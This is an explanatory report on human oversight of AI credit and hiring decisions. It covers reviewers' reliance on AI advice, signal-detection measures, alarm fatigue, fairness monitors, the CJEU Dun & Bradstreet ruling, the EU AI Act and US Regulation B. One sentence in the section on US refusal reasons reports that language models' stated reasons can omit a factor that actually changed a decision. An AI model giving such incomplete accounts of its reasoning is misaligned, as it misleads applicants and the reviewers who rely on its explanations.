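The researchers wanted applicants whose later performance they knew. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four digits as they could in five minutes. The same people said how much, from 0 to 300 points, they would repay if someone lent them 100 points and the money grew to 300. On average, they solved 61 sums and chose to repay 108 points.

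The researchers used these results to train AI systems to predict who would be in the top 30%. The discriminatory versions used age, education, income, a score from a short questionnaire (labelled "interview"), gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair versions left out gender and nationality, which is a weak standard of fairness, as Amsterdam's first welfare model showed.

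That summer, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Bankers earned more if the borrower they chose had repaid more, and human-resources staff earned more if the recruit they chose had solved more sums. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so staff with the discriminatory AI could see that a woman had lost marks for her gender. The researchers also told these staff that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

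### How often staff followed the advice

In the experiment described in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), people followed even the strongest AI recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper's statement that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI could easily be misread to mean that they usually followed it.

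The applicants they chose did no better than applicants picked at random:

| Who chose | Average repaid by borrowers, in points | Average sums solved by recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Staff with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Staff with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI alone | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Discriminatory AI alone | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The AI systems graded people from the same group of 528 that the researchers had used to train them, so the table probably overstates the systems' advantage.

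Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues discuss the same experiment in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They conclude that the staff showed *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject an AI's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The opposite tendency, accepting the advice without questioning it, is called *automation bias*.

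Aversion may be too strong a word for the staff's response. Among staff who decided alone, the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in choices. People who choose almost at random will reject nearly half of any advice, whether or not they distrust its source. The task was also far from their real work, because it had them choose applicants by guessing how generous they would be in a game.

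Despite the warning, the staff rated the discriminatory AI and the fair one as equally fair and accurate. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who said they had not. A bank that wants to know how its reviewers use a decision system should therefore look at their decisions rather than rely on a survey.

### What happened to discrimination

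The published estimates imply that staff who decided alone chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, although 51% of all participants had said they preferred men. German staff chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian staff chose each about equally often.

The advice still had some influence. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German staff continued to favour Germans. With the discriminatory AI, Italians' chances fell and choices shifted towards men. According to the conference paper and the longer report's summary, the discriminatory AI introduced a bias against women, but in the longer report's detailed analysis that reversal appears only among male staff.

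The discriminatory AI worked against the staff's own preference for women, so final decisions could look more balanced with it than with no AI. A lender that tracked group rates only in final decisions might conclude that its AI was harmless. The lender needs to track these rates separately for the AI's recommendations and the reviewers' decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a concern raised by Khan (2023), that even a fair AI can help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the competing man. If her true quality is 7 and his is 6, an accurate AI reports those scores and the manager hires the man. Without the AI, the manager might guess 8 and 5 and hire the woman. In the experiment, stated preferences affected choices about equally with and without an AI, which is some evidence against the concern.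 But the test was weak because participants hardly used the AI's advice, so they couldn't use it to discriminate more precisely.

### Whose side the reviewer is on

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards and held workshops with seven of them. Most liked using AI to process data but were warier of letting it guide decisions. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. An alarm about unfairness may have little effect on a reviewer who thinks this way, unless the bank has made clear that it wants unfair decisions overturned.

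Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. A lender can give that feedback only on the loans it approved, which could teach reviewers to refuse loans too often.

Many staff thought that people were better than AI at judging how the facts about an applicant fit together. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that their LIME explanations encouraged this belief, because LIME's simple weighted sums can hide how a model combines factors. But AI may be better at this than people, since other research suggests that people tend to add up factors one by one.

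### Overriding a credit system in practice

Staff in the experiment saw exactly the same facts about each applicant as the discriminatory AI, though they could weigh those facts differently. Real loan officers often know things about an applicant that the AI doesn't.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied German consumer lending through a roundtable and 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. In the process it describes, a system combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so a risk analyst examines the application and can decide largely independently.

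One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap, but the system registered no income. Recognizing the problem takes someone who has talked to the couple, and staff can then handle the case manually. The yellow light wouldn't help, because the system is missing a fact but isn't uncertain. A black-box monitor would probably miss the problem too, since other applicants with no recorded income would also be refused.

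The same freedom can harm applicants. In another example, a colleague wanted to turn down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in that industry. Some lenders will also refuse a loan that looks good on paper if an employee has a bad gut feeling about it. Züger and colleagues didn't measure how often overrides improved decisions, so their interviews can't show whether this freedom does more good than harm.

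The study found that staff often misunderstood the lending system. Interviewees said it followed fixed rules set by management and didn't use machine learning. Yet some employees who worked with it called it AI, and some experts greatly overestimated its abilities. Someone who believes the system has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to contradict it, even when it is only applying a rule about recorded income.

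Pay and blame also affect how staff respond. Bonuses for lending volume encourage staff to take more risks than bonuses for accurate forecasts. If employees face serious consequences for a bad loan that the system advised against, but none for following the system, they take a personal risk by overriding a recommendation to reject a loan. A monitor's alarm could give them some protection by documenting a reason to disagree.

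### Measuring a reviewer's judgement

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor measure of her skill, because she should follow good advice and reject bad advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe her task as *signal detection*, an approach that Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied to AI oversight in 2024. The reviewer looks for signs that a decision is faulty and intervenes once she has enough evidence. Her results depend on how well she tells faulty decisions from sound ones (her *sensitivity*) and how much evidence she needs to intervene (her *threshold*).

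To measure both, a lender needs her *hit rate*, the share of faulty decisions she overturns, and her *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound decisions she overturns. Here a false alarm is the reviewer's mistake and not the monitor's. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the threshold, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell faulty decisions from sound ones at all. A positive c means that she leans towards leaving decisions alone.

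Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are faulty. She overturns 50 of the faulty ones and 144 of the 900 sound ones, so her hit rate is 50% and her false-alarm rate is 16%. That gives d′ = 0 − (−1) = 1 and c = 0.5. The table compares this with two possible changes:

| Situation | Faulty refusals overturned | Sound refusals overturned | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
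| Her manager tells her to overturn only clear mistakes | 31 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| She gets better evidence instead | 69 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The manager's instruction makes the reviewer more cautious but no better at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, so she makes 84 fewer mistaken reversals but leaves 19 more applicants wrongly refused. With better evidence, she makes fewer errors of both kinds. A useful monitor should also reduce both. If its alarms only make her more willing to overturn refusals, she will correct more wrong refusals but also reverse more correct ones.

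The calculation requires knowing which decisions were faulty. A lender could mix files with known errors into a reviewer's normal work, but it would need many of them, because with only 20 planted errors, a measured hit rate of 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment had a known outcome for every applicant, and the staff's choices were no better than random, so their sensitivity to who would perform well was close to zero. Rejecting the AI's advice more or less readily wouldn't have helped much, because they had little ability to tell when it was wrong.

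### Too much trust and too many alarms

Automation bias can lower reviewers' sensitivity if they stop reading the files, or raise their threshold for overriding the system if they read carefully but hesitate to contradict it. Clear rules about overriding might help hesitant reviewers but not those who have stopped reading.

The evidence on how people use AI advice is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites research in which people relied too heavily on automated outputs and missed errors, but also cases in which operators caught them. Training and confidence scores have helped inconsistently. Fraud analysts worked faster once they saw a score, perhaps because they focused better or because they checked less.

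People may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their own professional judgement. Jussupow and colleagues (2021), also cited there, found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. If reviewers treat alarms the same way, those who most need a warning about bias will be the most likely to dismiss it.

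Working conditions can make over-reliance worse. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying alert when they watch passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Reviewers who rarely make a decision from scratch may also lose the expertise they need to spot a bad one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance, loss of skill and a weaker grasp of the situation among the risks when a person makes the final decision with an AI's help.

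Alarms are meant to counter this by directing attention to particular cases. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), Biewer and colleagues expect their fairness monitor at least to make users realise that an output needs checking. They also expect that users might learn with experience to predict when the system will be unfair. Neither expectation comes from tests with reviewers.

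An alarm can also lead reviewers to neglect the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a monitor checks the same 1,000 refusals and flags 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. If the reviewer reads only those 150 files and her judgement is as good as it was at first, she overturns 30 faulty refusals, compared with 50 when she read everything. Even with the better evidence from the table, she would overturn only about 41. She reads 85% fewer files and makes far fewer mistaken reversals, but 40 wrongly refused applicants get no review. The lender could use some of the saved time to have her read a random sample of the other 850 files.

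*Alarm fatigue* means responding less to alarms after too many false ones. The risk is greatest when faults are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 refusals were faulty and the monitor were just as accurate, it would raise about 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A reviewer who learns that 94% of alarms are false has good reason to demand more evidence before acting, and may start closing alarms without reading them. If she opened only half of them, she would see about three of the ten faulty refusals.

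The Joint Research Centre's experiment and the German interviews can't show how quickly this happens in lending, because neither involved a monitor's alarms. Researchers could easily extend the experiment by giving another group the discriminatory AI along with an alarm whenever changing an applicant's gender or nationality would change the overall grade. Comparing that group's choices with those of the 477 people who had only a general warning would show whether alarms about specific cases work better. Varying the share of false alarms would test for fatigue.

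### What a reviewer needs besides an alarm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Its framework lists the conditions a person needs to oversee an AI effectively. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. The person must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be feasible in the time available.

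The framework helps locate where oversight failed in the cases so far. The Dutch benefit reviewers lacked information because they saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. Staff with the discriminatory AI had the information on their screens, including the marks for gender, and were free to ignore the advice, so they must have failed to notice the information, interpret it or care about it. A monitor mainly makes information available and easier to notice, but it can't give a front-desk adviser the authority to approve a loan or the time to investigate.

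Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects single outputs, such as a decision to refuse one applicant. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads to changes in the system, and *compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. An alarm about a pair of similar applicants should go to the reviewer, but an alarm about a gap in approval rates should go to someone who can have the model changed. If the reviewer keeps overturning the same kind of refusal and nobody tells the developers, the system will keep making it.

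The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what, who may intervene and how they communicate. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but they haven't shown that organisations using it make fewer harmful decisions. When they filled it in for the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. A lender that sends every alarm to both the front desk and the risk analyst would create the same risk unless it decides which of them has to respond.

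## What the law requires lenders to explain and oversee

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her little about how it worked. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people in the EU may demand to know about such decisions.

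### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain its scores by saying that lenders make the decisions.

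Dun & Bradstreet told the woman, whom the court calls CK, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already complied, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers.

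The CJEU ruled instead that CK may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. If the score she received actually differed from the one behind the refusal, the company must also explain why.

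The court's reasoning starts from another GDPR right, the right to contest an automated decision. CK can't contest a decision effectively if she doesn't understand the reasons for it, and a page of mathematics wouldn't help most people understand them.

If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court ruled that out. An agency can still ask to keep its factor weights from an applicant, as SCHUFA did, but it can't make that decision itself.

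### Could a monitor supply the explanation?

One passage of the judgment says that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to describing a querying monitor, which measures such counterfactual dependence directly. The lender could tell our applicant that with €10,000 more income she would have scored 59 and still been refused, but that with one more year in the job she would have scored 71 and got the loan. She can understand both statements without seeing the formula.

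The passage leaves the decision to the Vienna court and doesn't establish that such statements are always enough. The lender still has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, including which data it used. A monitor can't establish which data were used, because a system may process data that don't affect its outputs, as the ethnicity-inferring model did. The lender has to get that list from the system's documentation or supplier.

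The answers must also come from the version of the system that made the decision, so a sensible first query is to resubmit the applicant's unchanged file and check that the result is the same. If Dun & Bradstreet had run CK's data through the system that served the phone operator, it should have got the poor result again, which would have obviously conflicted with the score it had given her.

Someone also has to choose which changes to report. The fairness monitor designed by Biewer and colleagues searches for the largest breach of its contract, so it may return a file that differs from the applicant's in several small ways. Such a file is useful to a reviewer but may only confuse an applicant. A lender that chose freely could report only the changes that made its system look reasonable. Varying each main entry by fixed amounts that are the same for everyone would be better.

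The judgment also conflicts with the designers' suggestion to restrict applicants' access to the monitor's results. The court treats such information as a possible way to meet the duty to explain, so a lender would probably need a better reason to withhold it than that applicants could use it.

Passive monitors raise a different problem because their evidence consists of other people's files. A lender can't simply show a refused applicant the file of a similar applicant it approved. If that file is needed to explain the refusal, the lender must first submit it to the regulator or a court. Synthetic applicants avoid this problem because their files don't contain a real person's private information.

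### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the changes the EU made in July 2026. The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer*, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

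An annex to the Act lists uses that count as *high-risk*, including assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the 2026 amendment didn't change the substance of this list. The lender's system that scored our applicant at 54 is therefore high-risk. The fraud exception covers the bank's system that wrongly flagged 9,990 honest payments, even if those errors kept some customers from paying their rent on time. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits have a separate entry with no fraud exception, so a model like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk.

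Three articles matter most for monitoring:

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can detect anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26, duties in use | The deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system according to the provider's instructions; suspend it and report if it may pose a serious risk |
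| 86, right to explanation | The deployer | On request, explain to an adversely affected person the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

A bank could comply with the monitoring duty in Article 26 without ever checking whether its system treats similar people similarly. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, which may not mention comparing similar applicants. Banks also meet this monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

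According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, from Agent Liability EU, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, as well as the solely automated decisions covered by the GDPR's rule. Applicants at the German banks where a risk analyst decides the yellow cases could therefore have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's part in the decision, which they might not have under the GDPR. A querying monitor could help explain how the score affected the outcome, but it can't show what the analyst thought.

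The Act also requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate automatically, generally for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records financial services law requires. Six months is short for a passive monitor, because the log of the spring approval might be gone by the time the lender refused our applicant in the autumn, and the monitor would then find no conflict.

### When the rules apply

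The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

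Many scoring systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because the Act will apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the amendment's preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. A supplier that sells a scoring product to one bank in November 2027 could therefore sell the unchanged product to other banks for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear from the preamble whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a significant change, which may be the most important question for lenders. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

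The date for Article 86 is harder to determine. The amendment didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, and every scoring system in use today predates December 2027. On the most natural reading, no lender has to answer a request under Article 86 yet, though applicants can already use the GDPR right that CK relied on.

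The amendment makes monitoring easier by letting more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias. To compare approval rates by ethnicity, a lender has to know applicants' ethnicity, which is among the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so a bank that buys its credit scores can use it, and so can a fraud department. The processing must be strictly necessary, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists further conditions, such as considering less sensitive or synthetic data first, limiting access and deleting the data promptly.

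### Is fairness monitoring legally required?

Baum and colleagues, who wrote before the EU adopted the Act, point out that providers must make oversight possible and correct faults that come to light, and that deployers must oversee the system in use. Fairness monitoring could help with all three duties. Baum and colleagues go further than the Act's text when they conclude that the law requires technical measures like their monitor if these are the only way to ensure effective human oversight.

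That condition is very hard to meet, because a lender could also track approval rates, compare real applicants with one another, have staff read a random sample of files, or use a scorecard simple enough to check by hand. The monitor would also have to make oversight effective, and no study has yet shown that it does.

According to Orrick, the 2026 amendment permits deployers to process sensitive data to detect bias but doesn't require bias detection. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for bias, but that duty doesn't require a lender to run a monitor on each decision.

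A more modest version of the claim is convincing. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect anomalies, and a reviewer who sees only a file and a score of 54 can't tell whether the score is anomalous. The law may therefore require the provider to give her a way to find out, such as a comparison with similar applicants, without specifying which method. The technical standards may narrow the options once they are finished.

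### Principal reasons for a refusal in the United States

American law has long required lenders to explain refusals, whatever technology they use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

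The commentary allows several methods for choosing the principal reasons behind a score. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose, for simplicity, that our lender's score is a sum of points for three factors:

| Factor | Our applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
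|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Debt ratio | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Years in the job | 24 | 18 | None |
| Total score | 54 | 61 | 7 |

By this method, the principal reason for the refusal is her debt ratio. The monitor's synthetic applicant has the same debt ratio but one more year in the job, so a lender that copied the difference into its letter would give her short time in the job as the reason. Yet she already has more points for time in the job than most people who just passed would need. Another year would have got her the loan because the score jumps at that point, but her time in the job isn't what held her score down compared with successful applicants.

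Other alarms are even less suitable as reasons, because a gap in approval rates doesn't concern any one file, and a conflict with a past decision may be due to an error in the past decision.

A querying monitor could be more useful for checking the reasons a lender plans to give. If the refusal letter cites the applicant's debt ratio, the monitor can lower the ratio in her file and check whether the score changes. If the score stays the same even at a ratio of zero, the lender should investigate before sending the letter. This check is especially relevant to language models, whose stated reasons can omit a factor that changed the decision, such as grammatical errors. A lender that copied those reasons into a refusal letter could leave out a principal reason.

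### Withdrawn guidance and the new Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once advised lenders on how to explain AI refusals. A 2022 circular said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they refused. For example, a lender shouldn't tick a box about insufficient income if its model refused someone because of their profession.

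The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an American non-profit, observes that the agency didn't question the documents' content and generally withdrew them because it no longer wanted to issue guidance. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation. But they have lost an official interpretation of it, and an applicant who disputes a vague letter has one less document to cite.

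The CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

The effects test, which matters for monitors that compare groups, allowed claims of *disparate impact*, where a rule neutral on its face harms a protected group more than others. If a lender requires three years in the job and its monitor finds that this rule leads to more refusals of women, that finding could have supported a claim under the old regulation, but the CFPB now reads the Act as not covering such claims. If a querying monitor instead changes only the applicant's sex and the score drops, the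 lender is treating women differently, which the Act still forbids. An American lender now has less legal reason to track approval rates, although they are often the best way to discover a problem. The position could change again, since Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation.

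### Guidance on managing models

Besides the rules on what lenders owe applicants they refuse, there is advice from bank regulators on keeping models reliable. On 17 April 2026, three American agencies replaced their main guidance on this, which dated from 2011. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and summarises the new version in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

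The guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and control their models. It also discusses models bought from outside suppliers, including how to validate them. Validation and monitoring include checking whether a model's design is sound and comparing its results with what happened later, such as whether borrowers defaulted as often as a credit model predicted. These checks mostly concern a model's overall performance. A model can predict defaults well on average and still give two nearly identical applicants very different scores, so a bank could follow the guidance and never notice such a pair.

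The OCC says the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many or complex models may also need it. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including its appendix on compliance issues.

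The definition of a model covers quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories, so it would include an ordinary credit score. It excludes lending software that only applies fixed rules with no such theory behind them. If an American bank used them, some of the German lending systems that staff mistook for AI might therefore fall outside the definition.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and rapidly changing. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems. For now, banks have detailed, voluntary advice on validating conventional models that score applicants, but not on validating language models used to review applications. Banks must give accurate reasons for a refusal whichever kind of model they use.
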